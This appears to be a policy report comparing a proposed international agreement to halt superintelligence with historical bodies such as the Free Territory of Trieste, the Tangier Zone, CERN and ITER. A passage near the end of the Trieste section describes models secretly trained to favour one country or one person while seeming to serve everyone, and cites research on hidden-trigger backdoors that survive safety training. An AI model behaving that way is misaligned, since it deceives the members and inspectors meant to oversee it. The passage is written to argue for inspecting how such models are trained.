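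Because the Council acts by consensus and nothing in the draft takes away an accused member's vote, the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection on its own soil or a finding against itself. The veto that Baruch wanted to remove would still protect the two most capable potential violators. Each would have some protection against the other, since it would have inspectors at the other's declared sites, receive all the technical body's information, and run its own intelligence operations.

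The draft avoids this problem by letting any member with "credible evidence" of a violation take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council. The target could be a member, a former member or a country that never joined. Except in an emergency, the attacker must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons as soon as security permits and stop once the threat has ended. Other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression or to retaliate.

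The Council would review the attack afterwards, but if the United States or China had carried it out, that country could block an unfavourable finding. In practice, each of these two strongest members could accuse, judge and punish, and the other could not lawfully stop it. Smaller members would have the same right to attack but would have to face the Council's judgement.

### Cutting off chips instead

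Exclusion from trade is a slower and much safer penalty. Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to countries outside the agreement. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries or use AI models there, unless the members tightened the rules. MacAskill's plan would end all AI-related trade with countries that refuse its terms.

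A penalty deters cheating when the harm it would do to the violator, multiplied by the chance that others will impose it, exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country thinks an air strike would do it 100 units of harm but has only a 5 percent chance of happening. The expected harm is 5. If exclusion from trade would do 20 units of harm and is 90 percent likely, the expected harm is 18, so the milder penalty deters more. But if the country makes most of its own chips, exclusion might do only 2 units of harm, which lowers the expected harm to 1.8. A trade ban would therefore work better against countries that import their chips than against the United States or China.

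Scher and colleagues keep force as a last resort because a trade ban leaves a country with the chips it already has. They would also let the Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw from the agreement.

### Leaving the agreement, and getting it started

A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. They suggest stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China each shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

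The paper also outlines one possible gradual path to the agreement, without recommending it. The path starts with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, limits on AI cyberattacks, and research on verification. The two countries would then open secure channels between officials, warn each other of large training runs, and confidentially disclose their most consequential systems and the locations of their data centres. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 would fit among these early measures.

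The order of steps would be easier to agree on than in 1946, because the United States and China both have advanced AI and could make the same concession at the same time. Each would have to declare its chips within the same 120 days. But the United States would give up a lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and China might have to reveal more information that the United States didn't already have.

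A halt would also be easy to reverse because the chips would still exist, which makes it less risky to begin but easier to break. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of AI in the meantime. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and rely on monitoring. They chose this in 2025, when they thought existing models could do little to advance the creation of superintelligence. If models become able to do AI research largely by themselves, inspectors would have to check what every large data centre was using them for. Scher and colleagues expect that to be much harder than detecting training.

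### Escalation, mistaken accusations and two reluctant powers

Military enforcement could start the kind of war that an agreement is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty allows, and that clear rules strengthen deterrence and make abuse less likely. They also expect that attackers could disable data centres with little harm to people nearby. Their precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

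None of these targets had nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would be far more dangerous, and the country under attack would be the least likely to keep a promise not to retaliate. The draft also relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would not accept that training an AI model is an armed attack.

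The accusation might also be wrong. Suppose intelligence services watch 1,000 innocent sites, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of looking like a secret project in any year. They would raise about one false alarm a year. If a real secret project appeared once every twenty years and they always caught it, about twenty of every twenty-one alarms would be false. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 citing weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors found no stockpiles afterwards.

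Scher and colleagues rely on quick explanations and challenge inspections to clear up such mistakes. The draft allows up to twenty challenge inspections a year in each member's territory, which would be plenty in this example. They hope deadlines of hours and days are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling. But the emergency exception lets a frightened government attack first, and the United States and China could each refuse the inspection that would clear them. Allowing challenge inspections without the accused country's consent would reduce the danger, though both countries might then refuse to join.

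The whole plan depends on the United States and China. Scher and colleagues concede that neither was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt, and Trump still opposed limits when he spoke in Shenzhen. The two countries would also have to agree on how to include Taiwan and its chip industry, although China claims the island. They suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

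MIRI's researchers believe leaders would find the political will if they understood the risk of extinction. The history of 1946 only partly supports this. Many Americans, including officials, expected atomic weapons to destroy cities in any future major war, and this fear helped a radical plan become official policy. But most policymakers looked only about a decade ahead and were confident of keeping their lead, so they worried more about losing their advantage than about an arms race. To accept the MIRI agreement, leaders in Washington and Beijing would have to believe that superintelligence is dangerous even for the country that builds it first.

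## Choosing a neutral head: why Trieste never had a governor

Under the MIRI draft, one official could tighten the limits on AI overnight, but the United States and China would first have to agree on who that official should be. The great powers failed to agree on a governor for the Free Territory of Trieste, which they created in 1947. Its detailed statute gave the governor a central role. The powers discussed candidates for more than a year but appointed none, and the territory never began to work as a state.

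Both Italy and Yugoslavia claimed Trieste, a port at the northern end of the Adriatic, after the Second World War. The Free Territory of Trieste covered about 800 square kilometres and had fewer than 400,000 inhabitants (Bianchini, 2025, *Creation of Trieste Free Territory*). British and American troops held Zone A, which was the city and its surroundings, and Yugoslav troops held Zone B, to the south.

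### A strong governor or a strong assembly

The United States, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia each submitted a draft statute to the Paris Peace Conference of 1946. All five drafts provided for an elected assembly, a council of government and an official appointed by the UN Security Council. They differed most in how much power they gave that official.

The Western powers wanted a strong governor, even though a powerful assembly might seem to favour Italy because most of the inhabitants were Italian. Western delegates thought the Yugoslavs were more determined and physically stronger, and would take over if nobody stood above local politics. The Soviet draft gave the assembly most of the power. The governor could return a law he thought broke the statute, and appeal to the Security Council if the assembly insisted, but he had no executive role. The Slav countries also wanted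 a customs union between the territory and Yugoslavia, and a Yugoslav say over its currency and foreign relations. The Soviet draft would therefore probably have favoured Yugoslavia, while the Western one would have protected the Italians.

The final statute was closer to the Western draft. The text is in the UN Conciliation Commission for Palestine's *Free Territory of Trieste*, circulated in March 1949 to a committee on the future of Jerusalem. The assembly would make laws and form a council of government to run daily affairs. The governor could return laws, suspend administrative measures, block treaties, and appoint judges and the director of public security. In an emergency, he could give direct orders and take control of the security services. One text discussed in Paris would also have let him declare a state of siege, but the final statute left this out.

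The governor would have won most deadlocks. A law that he had returned, and that the assembly refused to change, could take effect only if the Security Council ordered it. Any permanent member could veto that order, so the governor needed only one ally among the five. He would also have been hard to remove, because any permanent member could block the Council from suspending or dismissing him for failing in his duties. His term was five years and renewable. This strength made the powers more cautious about choosing a governor, since a power that accepted the wrong person would have been stuck with him for years.

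The governor could not be a citizen of Italy, Yugoslavia or the Free Territory, but he could come from anywhere else, including the United States or the Soviet Union. The Security Council had to consult Italy and Yugoslavia before appointing him but did not need their consent. The UN would pay him, and he and his staff could take instructions only from the Security Council.

### The search for a governor

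In December 1946, the American, British, French and Soviet foreign ministers promised to do their utmost to have a governor ready on the day the peace treaty with Italy took effect. The UN Security Council's *Four Hundred and Eleventh Meeting* (1949) contains the fullest accounts of what followed, in which the British and Soviet delegates blamed each other for the delay.

By the British account, the Soviet Union caused most of the delay in 1947. Britain raised the subject with Gromyko in January, and in February he received a list of five candidates. He had no comment on them and proposed no one himself until April, when the other powers rejected his candidate. Britain, China and the United States each said they could accept several people besides their own choice, but Gromyko would accept only the candidates his government had told him to propose. By June there were three. UN Security Council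 records show that he also argued that month that the Council could not discuss the appointment until states had ratified the treaty. This left almost no time to keep the ministers' promise.

On 2 September, Britain proposed a Swiss colonel named Flückiger. A subcommittee of the Council had no objection to him, according to the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik. The treaty took effect on 15 September without a governor. Later that month, the Council considered a shortlist of three. Most delegations could accept more than one of them, but the Soviet Union still supported only its own candidate.

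In October, the permanent members asked Italy and Yugoslavia to find a candidate together, but they failed. The Soviet Union finally said it could accept one person besides its own choice, but the other powers did not agree on him. Britain then said it would not support anyone whom either Italy or Yugoslavia had rejected. The statute gave those two countries only a right to be consulted, but Britain in effect offered each of them a veto, so seven governments could now block an appointment instead of five.

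By early 1948, the Western powers were the ones delaying. Malik recalled that in January the British and American delegates said they had no instructions, and that in March Britain rejected all eight candidates then before the Council. On 20 March, the United States, Britain and France proposed returning the whole territory to Italy.

Italy was to vote four weeks later, and the Communists had some chance of winning. The Western powers had also offered to return Zone A alone, but the Italian prime minister, Alcide De Gasperi, feared that accepting would look like abandoning Zone B. This account comes from *The Tripartite Declaration That Never Came True* (Multimedia Documentation Center of Julian Istrian Fiumana Dalmatian Culture), which takes the side of the Italians who left the region. It describes the tripartite proposal as useful in the campaign because Moscow had to refuse it, which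 put the Italian Communists in an awkward position. Malik also called the proposal an election manoeuvre.

In February 1949, Malik announced that the Soviet Union would accept Flückiger. The Western powers could hardly call him unsuitable, since Britain had proposed him, and they did not do so. The British delegate said his government was "not prepared in the circumstances to consider the appointment of a Governor". The American delegate thought a discussion would serve no purpose, and the French delegate said that the choice of a governor was no longer the question. The UN Security Council's *Four Hundred and Twelfth Meeting* (1949) shows that Malik took the British answer as a request for more time, and that the British delegate corrected him four days later. The Council dropped the matter without voting on Flückiger, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Appointment of Governor of Trieste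 Shelved* (1949).

### Why nobody needed the post filled

According to United Nations records, the Ukrainian delegate told the Security Council in May 1949 that the disagreements over candidates had been a pretext. He was largely right about the Western powers in 1949. But the Soviet Union had also turned down acceptable candidates in 1947, and each government involved kept something valuable while the post was empty.

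The military commands would continue to run their zones until the governor took office. Britain, the United States and Yugoslavia could then each keep up to 5,000 troops in the territory at his disposal for ninety days. These troops would have to leave within the next forty-five days unless he told the Security Council that he still needed them. Appointing a governor could therefore have ended all three occupations in about four and a half months.

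| Government | What it kept without a governor | What it risked by accepting one |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | Troops in Trieste and control of the port | A weak new state beside Yugoslavia |
| Yugoslavia | Zone B, which it was reorganising on its own model | Its control of Zone B |
| Italy | Close financial ties with Zone A and hope of regaining the territory | An independent Trieste that would be harder to reclaim |
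| Soviet Union, until mid-1948 | An ally's control of Zone B | A strong governor who might side with the West |

The Soviet Union's interests changed when it broke with Yugoslavia in June 1948. It no longer had an ally in Zone B, and a governor might have removed Yugoslav as well as Western troops. Supporters of Stalin had also taken over the territory's Communist party, according to Alternator, a Slovenian science magazine. This may explain why in 1949 Moscow accepted a candidate it had not supported in 1947. Moscow may also have expected the West to refuse, in which case it would give up nothing by making the offer.

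The Western governments had a stronger argument than their critics admitted. They said Yugoslavia had made Zone B part of its own police state, so a governor could no longer unite the two zones. The American delegate feared that an independent Trieste would be vulnerable to an indirect takeover like the one in Czechoslovakia in 1948. The statute partly supports this fear. The governor could call on the foreign troops, but each government could refuse to let its troops take part in an operation. To take over Zone B, he would have needed Yugoslavia to cooperate, or Britain and the United States to be willing to confront it. A governor who arrived in September 1947 would have had a better chance of uniting the zones, though still not a good one.

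A better search would not have solved this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values the best available governor at 60 and the existing occupation at 70. It will reject every candidate, however long the list. If the occupation had to be replaced by a temporary outside administrator, whom the government values at 50, it would accept the governor it had rejected. The outcome depends on what happens when nobody is appointed, which in Trieste meant that the armies stayed.

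The statute allowed the Security Council to name a provisional governor if the governor died, became disabled, or was suspended or dismissed. It had no rule for a failure to agree on the first governor, or for a term that ended without a successor. Even a provisional governor would have needed the Council's approval, so the same veto could have blocked him.

The drafters had planned for deadlock elsewhere. If the assembly failed to pass a budget, the previous one continued. If the two sides in a legal dispute could not agree on a third arbitrator within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to choose one. They could have written a similar rule for appointing the governor, but it would have removed a veto that the great powers wanted to keep.

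### From an empty post to partition

The two zones grew further apart. In 1952, the Yugoslav leader Josip Broz Tito proposed that Italian and Yugoslav governors take turns running a united territory, but the Western powers preferred to divide it. In October 1953, Britain and the United States announced that they would leave Zone A to Italy. Crowds in Yugoslavia attacked British and American diplomatic and cultural buildings, and Italy and Yugoslavia already had troops at the border. Four days after the announcement, the Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council to take up the appointment of a governor again, and the item was on the Council's agenda that autumn. The Western powers suspended their plan. In November, police killed six people during riots in Trieste.

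In October 1954, Britain, the United States, Italy and Yugoslavia agreed in London to divide the territory. Italy took over Zone A, including the city, and Yugoslavia took over Zone B with small additions. A treaty made the border permanent in 1975. Some people in Trieste still question whether the Free Territory legally ended, and Coloni and Clegg (2022), in *Reflections on the status of the Free Territory of Trieste*, consider the prospects of appointing a provisional governor.

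### Three meanings of "neutral"

A neutral head can mean someone from a country outside the dispute, someone who takes no orders from any government, or someone whom all sides accept. A candidate can meet one of these standards and fail the others. Flückiger was Swiss, and the statute would have forbidden him to take orders from governments. Britain had proposed him and the Soviet Union later accepted him, but they never wanted him in office at the same time. A government's acceptance depends on both its opinion of the candidate and whether it wants the post filled.

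The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev doubted that an international official could be independent. He told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. In September 1960, he had already proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with three officials, one each from the Western, communist and non-aligned countries. He was angry with the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, over the UN's operation in the Congo, which he thought served Western interests.

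Hammarskjöld answered in a 1961 lecture at Oxford. He accepted that international officials have sympathies of their own, but argued that they could keep these from influencing their actions by following the UN Charter and the decisions of UN members. This is a reasonable standard, but it gives less guidance when those decisions are vague, as they were in the Congo. Khrushchev's plan would have replaced one person's possible bias with a permanent risk of deadlock, because the three officials would have had to agree. The great powers could already veto decisions in the Security Council, and the plan would have let them veto how the UN carried those decisions out as well.

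Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, and the Charter had no rule for replacing him. The Soviet Union at first used the vacancy to press for three officials in his place. But within seven weeks the members had appointed U Thant, a Burmese diplomat from a non-aligned country who was acceptable to both superpowers, as acting Secretary-General. The superpowers may have agreed more easily than they had in Trieste because neither controlled the UN's headquarters staff while the post was empty, and because many newly independent states wanted someone in charge.

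The removal of José Bustani tested whether the head of an international organisation could remain independent of governments. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of weapons. Its members reappointed him unanimously in 2000, a year before his first term ended. In 2002, the United States accused him of mismanagement and called for his removal. Bustani and his supporters believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, because inspections there could have weakened the case for war. That April, members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions.

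Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases from many international bodies. In July 2003, it ruled his dismissal unlawful. The judges held that member states could not end the appointment of an organisation's head whenever they liked, because fixed terms protect the independence of the office. They awarded him the pay he would have received for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros in moral damages. But Bustani did not return to the post, which another diplomat had held for a year by then, and the ruling did not protect the organisation from the pressure that had removed him.

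The head of the Board of Peace for Gaza makes no claim to neutrality. In November 2025, Security Council resolution 2803 welcomed the Board as a transitional administration and endorsed a plan naming Donald Trump as the Board's chairman. Thirteen members voted in favour, and Russia and China abstained. Trump leads the government of Israel's closest ally, so he is neither independent of governments nor from a country outside the dispute. Hamas, the armed group that had governed Gaza, rejected the resolution.

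The Board of Peace solved the problem that defeated the Free Territory of Trieste, which never had a governor. Its charter, signed in Davos in January 2026, names Trump as chairman and requires him to have a successor of his own choosing designated at all times. He can be replaced only if he resigns or if the executive board, whose members he selects, unanimously finds him incapable. The post is therefore very unlikely to fall vacant, but the other members have almost no way to remove a chairman who abuses it. The Security Council has more leverage because its authorisation of the Board expires at the end of 2027 unless the Council extends it.

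Supporters can argue that a powerful partisan gets more done than a neutral official without backing. Israel has strong reasons to listen to an American president, whereas the Senate of Danzig could safely ignore an Irish diplomat. This argument is strongest when the head's government is willing to press its own ally. It would be much less persuasive to China if an American president asked to chair a joint AI project, because the United States would be one of the rivals.

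### How to fill the post, and how to protect it

The simplest remedy for a deadlock is to let an outsider choose. In Bosnia, the 1995 peace agreement left the dispute over the town of Brčko to three arbitrators. The two sides could not agree on the third, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed him, as the agreement provided. A treaty for an AI authority could include a similar rule with a deadline. But the members would then argue over who should make the appointment, and a side that never accepted the head might cooperate little.

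Members could keep more control by striking names from a list. If two sides start with nine candidates and each may strike four, at least one candidate always remains. With five sides and four strikes each, the list would need twenty-one names. This guarantees a result, but whoever writes the list has great influence over who is chosen, and the remaining candidate may simply be the one the members know least about.

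An automatic interim head, usually a deputy, prevents a gap while members argue. A side that likes the deputy has a reason to block a permanent successor, so the interim head should have enough power to keep the organisation running but not to make decisions that are hard to undo. A new authority has no deputy yet, so the founding treaty would have to name one. The foreign ministers could also have delayed the peace treaty with Italy until they had chosen a governor for Trieste, but then a quarrel over one official would have held up the peace.

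Another option is to let the outgoing head stay. The Soviet Union turned against the first UN Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, over his support for the defence of South Korea, and vetoed a second term for him in 1950. The General Assembly responded by extending his term by three years. This kept the post filled, but the Soviet Union, which Lie needed to work with, refused to recognise him. He announced his resignation in 1952.

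Fixed terms make a head less dependent on the members' approval from day to day, especially if the term is not renewable. But they also create regular vacancies, which a member may exploit by blocking new appointments. From 2017, the United States blocked appointments to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new cases. A government that lost a trade dispute could then avoid a final ruling by appealing to a body that could not meet. Longer terms create fewer vacancies to block, but they also keep a poor choice in office for longer.

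Protection from dismissal could include a list of permitted grounds, a hearing and a high voting threshold. Bustani's opponents needed two thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions did not count. If they had needed two thirds of the roughly 145 members, their 48 votes would have been less than half the number required. A tribunal that could rule before the dismissal took effect would have protected him better than the one that ruled fifteen months later.

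Strong protection against dismissal may prevent members from removing a dangerous head in time. For an AI authority, this could be disastrous, since the head might approve a large training run or release a model within days. One solution is to make suspension quick and dismissal slow. A modest majority could suspend the head for a few weeks, and the deputy would take over while a tribunal examined the charges. To discourage members from suspending the head for political reasons, the treaty could limit how often they did so and bar the deputy from approving anything that members could not reverse.

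Collective leadership avoids the need to find one person everyone trusts. The League's five-member commission in the Saar could work because it decided by majority. Khrushchev's three officials would have needed to agree, which is much riskier when their governments are rivals. Tito's alternating governors would have avoided daily deadlock, but each could have used his turn to place supporters in the police and the civil service. Taking turns would be even worse for AI, because a year in charge during a period of rapid progress could decide who controlled the technology afterwards.

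### Who would lead an AI project

The official head of an AI project might not be the person in control. In the plan MacAskill published with Forethought, the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. A board would represent every country with more than 1 percent of the investment. The board could appoint a neutral director, but the contractor's chief executive would command the engineers and know far more about the system. That executive would answer to shareholders and be subject to the law of the company's home country. Intelsat accepted a similar arrangement when COMSAT managed its satellites.

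If the director's post were empty, the company would probably keep working under its existing contract. It would then be in the same position as the armies in Trieste, and its home government might see little need to fill the vacancy quickly. The contract could discourage delay by stopping new training runs and releases after a set number of days without a director. That would give the leading country a reason to compromise, but it would also give a member that wanted to slow the project a reason to cause a vacancy.

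The director would also need direct authority over the contractor, including the right to enter its data centres, question its staff and stop a training run. A threat to dismiss the contractor would be believable only if someone else could take over the work. Hiring two companies would help, though it would cost more and give more people access to the model's secrets.

Forethought proposes dividing the model weights among the founders so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. If it proves feasible, this would add a technical check. But with today's ordinary methods, a model has to be decrypted to run, so the check would do little against anyone who already had access to a running copy.

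A neutral director with full authority over the contractor would not be enough if the AI favoured someone else. Developers could train a model to favour one country, or to obey one person while appearing to serve everyone. The people it favoured might then keep control of the project after losing their posts. The Trieste statute barred the governor's staff, as well as the governor, from taking instructions from governments. An AI project could do much of its work with AI instead of human staff, so it would need a similar rule for its models. They would have to follow instructions given through the authority's agreed procedures and refuse to help anyone, including the director, get around a vote.

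This rule would add protection that no rule about the director can provide, but it would be hard to enforce. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model could be trained to behave differently when its input contained a hidden trigger, and that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Inspectors would therefore need to test the finished model and also examine how developers trained it, including the data they used and the changes they made. Experts from several countries would have to take part, since each country would worry most about loyalties that the others had built into the model.

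The rule would also have to settle whose instructions the model follows when the members cannot agree on a director. If the treaty leaves this open, whoever has access to the machines will decide, most likely the contractor's engineers. A safer rule would let the model continue approved work but refuse new tasks of any consequence until the members, or an interim director named in advance, authorise them.

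## Money, law and staff: Tangier, CERN and ITER

Even a director everyone accepts needs money, staff and a law to sign contracts under. The International Zone of Tangier had all of these from 1925, and for fifteen years nobody attacked it. It still struggled with ordinary tasks such as raising a tax or running a single postal service, because its founders had let people who benefited from the existing arrangements veto changes.

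### The rules of the Tangier Zone

Tangier is a Moroccan port on the Strait of Gibraltar. France and Spain left it out when they divided Morocco into two protectorates in 1912, and in December 1923 they agreed with Britain to run it jointly. The UN Conciliation Commission for Palestine's *Statute of the Tangier Zone* reproduces their convention as revised in 1928. The convention made the zone permanently neutral and banned military bases. The Sultan of Morocco remained sovereign in name. His representative, the mendoub, governed the Moroccan inhabitants and chaired the Legislative Assembly, but had no vote in it.

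The Assembly had 27 members, none of them elected. Foreign consuls nominated 18, and the mendoub nominated six Muslims and three Jews. The consuls also formed a Committee of Control, which could veto a law within 15 days if a majority found that it broke the statute. An Administrator carried out the Assembly's decisions.

The powers divided the senior posts by nationality. For the first six years, the Administrator had to be French, and his assistants for health, finance and justice had to be Spanish, British and Italian. If the Committee had one of them removed, his successor had to come from the same country. These posts helped to win support. Italy had stayed out in 1923, when the plan gave it only two seats in the Assembly, according to the UN Conciliation Commission for Palestine's *Status of Tangier*. The 1928 revision gave Italy a third seat, a judge and the post of assistant for justice,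 and it joined.

Much of the zone's money was committed in advance. Customs receipts went first to the customs service, old Moroccan loans, and the debts of the railway and port companies. If the receipts fell short, the zone had to make up the difference from its other revenue. France and Spain paid almost a third of the cost of the police, 700,000 francs out of 2.2 million a year. The zone could not employ more than 250 policemen unless every consul agreed.

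The court was the best-prepared institution. Before 1925, foreigners in Tangier answered to their own consuls' courts. The convention replaced these with a Mixed Court of European judges and had experts draw up seven codes of law for it, so businesses knew which rules applied to their contracts. But the United States never joined the convention, and its citizens remained under their consul's jurisdiction. The judges were not fully independent either. A later convention, published by the UK Foreign Office (1955), let the government that nominated a judge ask for his removal if he neglected his duties or damaged the court's standing.

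### How the zone came to serve its own legislators

The historian Anna Ross found that the Assembly's members used their position to protect their fortunes. Her main example is Isaac Abensur, a banker and property owner who led the city's Jewish community and had British backing. He sat in the Assembly for decades, and later generations of his family followed him. Ross says he and other members with property, banking and trading interests refused to raise taxes throughout the zone's existence. Tangier became one of the least taxed and least regulated places in the world, and companies moved there to avoid taxes elsewhere.

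Ross cites only one letter as evidence of the refusal, and it dates from December 1940, so it cannot show what the Assembly did after the war. But the statute makes her account plausible. It names taxes on imports, property, and goods such as alcohol, sugar, tea and coffee, but none on income. Changing many of these taxes required three quarters of the Committee of Control, so if eight consuls voted, three could block a change. The Assembly could probably have introduced a new tax by an ordinary vote, but its members would have been among the first to pay it. Poorer Moroccans, who had most to gain from better public services, could not vote anyone out.

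The arrangement was meant to end the rivalry over Tangier, but the seats also gave governments a reason to compete for property there. The convention allotted seats partly by each country's property interests in the city. *Property and the end of empire in international zones, 1919–1947* (Ross, 2024) shows that France and Spain therefore encouraged their citizens to bid for land and buildings confiscated from Germans after the First World War. The convention fixed each country's number of seats, so these purchases could change it only when the powers next renegotiated.

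The postal service failed for a simpler reason. Several empires had run their own post offices in Tangier before the war, and the statute let them keep these until the Committee of Control unanimously approved a common service. It never did, and the rival systems survived into the middle of the century. A court could settle the quarrel over Polish letterboxes in Danzig by interpreting a treaty, but it could not have helped in Tangier, where the statute plainly allowed each power to refuse.

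Legal uncertainty made all this worse. Ross found that the ownership of many buildings in the interwar zones stayed as unsettled as the zones' legal status. Officials had to trace owners, collect records and hold auctions before they could transfer a property, and the treaties gave them little guidance.

Low taxes suited the powers, even if they failed others. The powers had created the zone to keep one another out and keep trade open, and for fifteen years it did both. They had little reason to press for better schools or drains, which would have cost their own merchants money.

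### Occupation, restoration and the end

Spanish-led troops occupied Tangier on 14 June 1940, the day the German army entered Paris. Spain said its only aim was to secure the zone's neutrality, according to Hansard (1940). In November, the Spanish commander announced that the Committee of Control and the Assembly would cease to function and that he would govern the zone himself. Hansard's account of his notice does not mention the Mixed Court. Britain had more urgent concerns and accepted the occupation, according to the historian Susana Sueiro Seoane in *La ciudad de los espías*.

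Spain then controlled the zone's revenue as well as its territory. In 1941 and 1942, Spanish officials took customs and tax money meant for public works and used it to buy private property. American and British diplomats saw the purchases as preparation for bargaining after the war, and Britain urged its citizens in Tangier not to sell.

British and American pressure restored the international administration in October 1945. The new terms (UK Foreign Office, 1946) offered the United States and the Soviet Union seats on the Committee of Control but kept much of the old structure. Over the next decade, European businesses moved money to Tangier from colonies that were nearing independence. Morocco became independent in 1956. That October, it and eight other governments signed the *Final Declaration of the International Conference of Tangier* (UK Parliament) to settle the end of the zone. The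 Moroccan government at first left Tangier's economy alone, and tax evaders and shell companies kept coming, according to Time's *Morocco Cleaning Up Tangier*.

### CERN: cash and one vote each

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has avoided most of these problems since twelve states founded it in 1954. It now has 25 member states. They pay in cash, in proportion to their recent national income, and together contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. Germany pays about a fifth. Each state has one vote in the governing Council, whatever it pays, but normally loses that vote if it falls about two years behind on its contributions.

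Members also want contracts for their companies. CERN compares what each country's industry earns from it with what the country contributes. For many supplies, the lowest suitable bid wins, but a company from a country that has earned too little can take the contract by matching that price if its own bid was within 20 percent of it. CERN's engineers still write the specification and choose what to buy, so the rule spreads contracts among members at little extra cost.

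A member can still use its money as leverage. In 1968, Britain refused to join the plan for a much larger accelerator, and the project stalled until it changed its mind more than two years later, after CERN had found a cheaper design. In 1996, Germany wanted to pay less because of the cost of reunification. It had only one vote, but the other members could not easily replace its money, and the Council agreed to cut every member's contribution.

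CERN also has an unusually easy task. Its convention forbids military work and requires CERN to publish its results, so members have few secrets to fight over. It employs only about 2,600 people. More than 10,000 other scientists use its machines while their own universities and institutes pay them.

### ITER: parts instead of cash

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU covers five elevenths of the construction cost, and the others cover one eleventh each. The members provide about 90 percent of these contributions in kind, as finished parts that each member orders from its own industry.

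ITER's members wanted to learn how to build fusion reactors, so they divided even closely related parts among themselves. Europe and South Korea share the nine sectors of the steel vessel that will hold the hot fuel. Six of the seven members made superconducting cable for one set of magnets, although an ordinary customer would probably have chosen one or two suppliers.

Members receive a fixed credit for each part they supply, whatever it costs them. This protects the other members from overruns, but a design change ordered by ITER's central staff can cost a member money without earning it more credit. For years, the central staff had little cash to settle the resulting disputes. In 2015, the members gave a new director-general more authority and a reserve fund to pay for changes.

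In 2006, ITER's members expected to spend about 5 billion euros on construction and to start the machine in 2016. By the early 2020s, the estimate was around 20 billion euros. In 2024, ITER's management presented a new schedule that added about 5 billion euros. Under that schedule, research would begin in 2034 and operation with real fusion fuel in 2039. The total is hard to know because members do not report the cost of their parts in a comparable way. In 2018, the US Department of Energy put it at $65 billion, about three times ITER's own figure at the time, and ITER rejected the estimate.

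The division of parts caused only some of this delay. Nobody had built such a machine before, and the pandemic closed factories. But engineers found that the edges of some vessel sectors did not match the design closely enough to be welded, and that pipes on the heat shields had cracked. In 2023, they had to lift an installed sector back out of the pit.

The great political advantage of payment in kind is that governments can spend the money at home. Russia shipped a large magnet to France for ITER in late 2022, months after invading Ukraine and while the EU was imposing sanctions on it, and a cash payment would have been easier to stop. In its 2008 budget, the US Congress cut a planned contribution to ITER from $160 million to about $10 million. If ITER had depended on cash from seven parliaments this reluctant, it might never have collected enough to start.

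### Finding a trillion dollars

An AI project would need far more money, and much sooner. MacAskill's plan for Forethought assumes that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if compute keeps growing at its recent rate. That is several hundred times CERN's yearly income. He also wants the project's runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, which would cost even more. He concedes that even $1 trillion might be politically hard to raise. The forecast extends a trend that a shortage of money or electricity could interrupt, but an authority would face the same difficulties even if the run cost a tenth as much.

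If buyers took up all the shares on offer, the United States would owe about $580 billion of a $1 trillion run, the other eight founders together about $170 billion, and the buyers the rest. Few parliaments could approve such sums in an ordinary annual budget. The amount would also be hard to predict: if the cost of a leading run tripled every year, a budget set two years ahead at today's cost would cover only a ninth of the cost.

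The project could collect yearly contributions as CERN does, accept goods and services as ITER does, sell shares as Intelsat in effect did by tying votes to investment, or fund itself by selling its AI. A reluctant member could withhold something different in each case.

| Way of paying | What a reluctant member can withhold | Effect of a pause in development |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Its next payment, or support for a new programme | Income continues while parliaments stay patient |
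| Goods and services | Its parts, or their quality and punctuality | Members may stop deliveries, and parts already delivered lose value |
| Equity | Its money for the next round of shares | Profits come later, and investors may refuse to buy more |
| Sales | Its purchases and access to its market | Old models still sell, but income falls as rivals improve |

Basing contributions on national income would be hard to combine with one vote per state, because the United States would pay roughly 60 percent of the founders' total and have one vote in nine. CERN can give each member one vote regardless of what it pays because no member pays much more than a fifth of the total. Equity suits an unequal group better, which is why MacAskill chose it. Members also can't easily take back money they have spent on shares, so they have leverage mainly before each new funding round. But the largest shareholder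 could still refuse to fund the next training run unless the others accepted its terms, just as the race was becoming most intense.

Sales cannot pay for the first model. Later, they would free the authority from relying on parliaments for money but make it depend on its customers, the largest of which would probably be American companies and government agencies. The authority would also earn more by releasing models sooner. If its engineers found a dangerous flaw, a pause would cut the income that paid their salaries. This is the strongest reason to pay for safety work from contributions, even if shares and sales pay for everything else.

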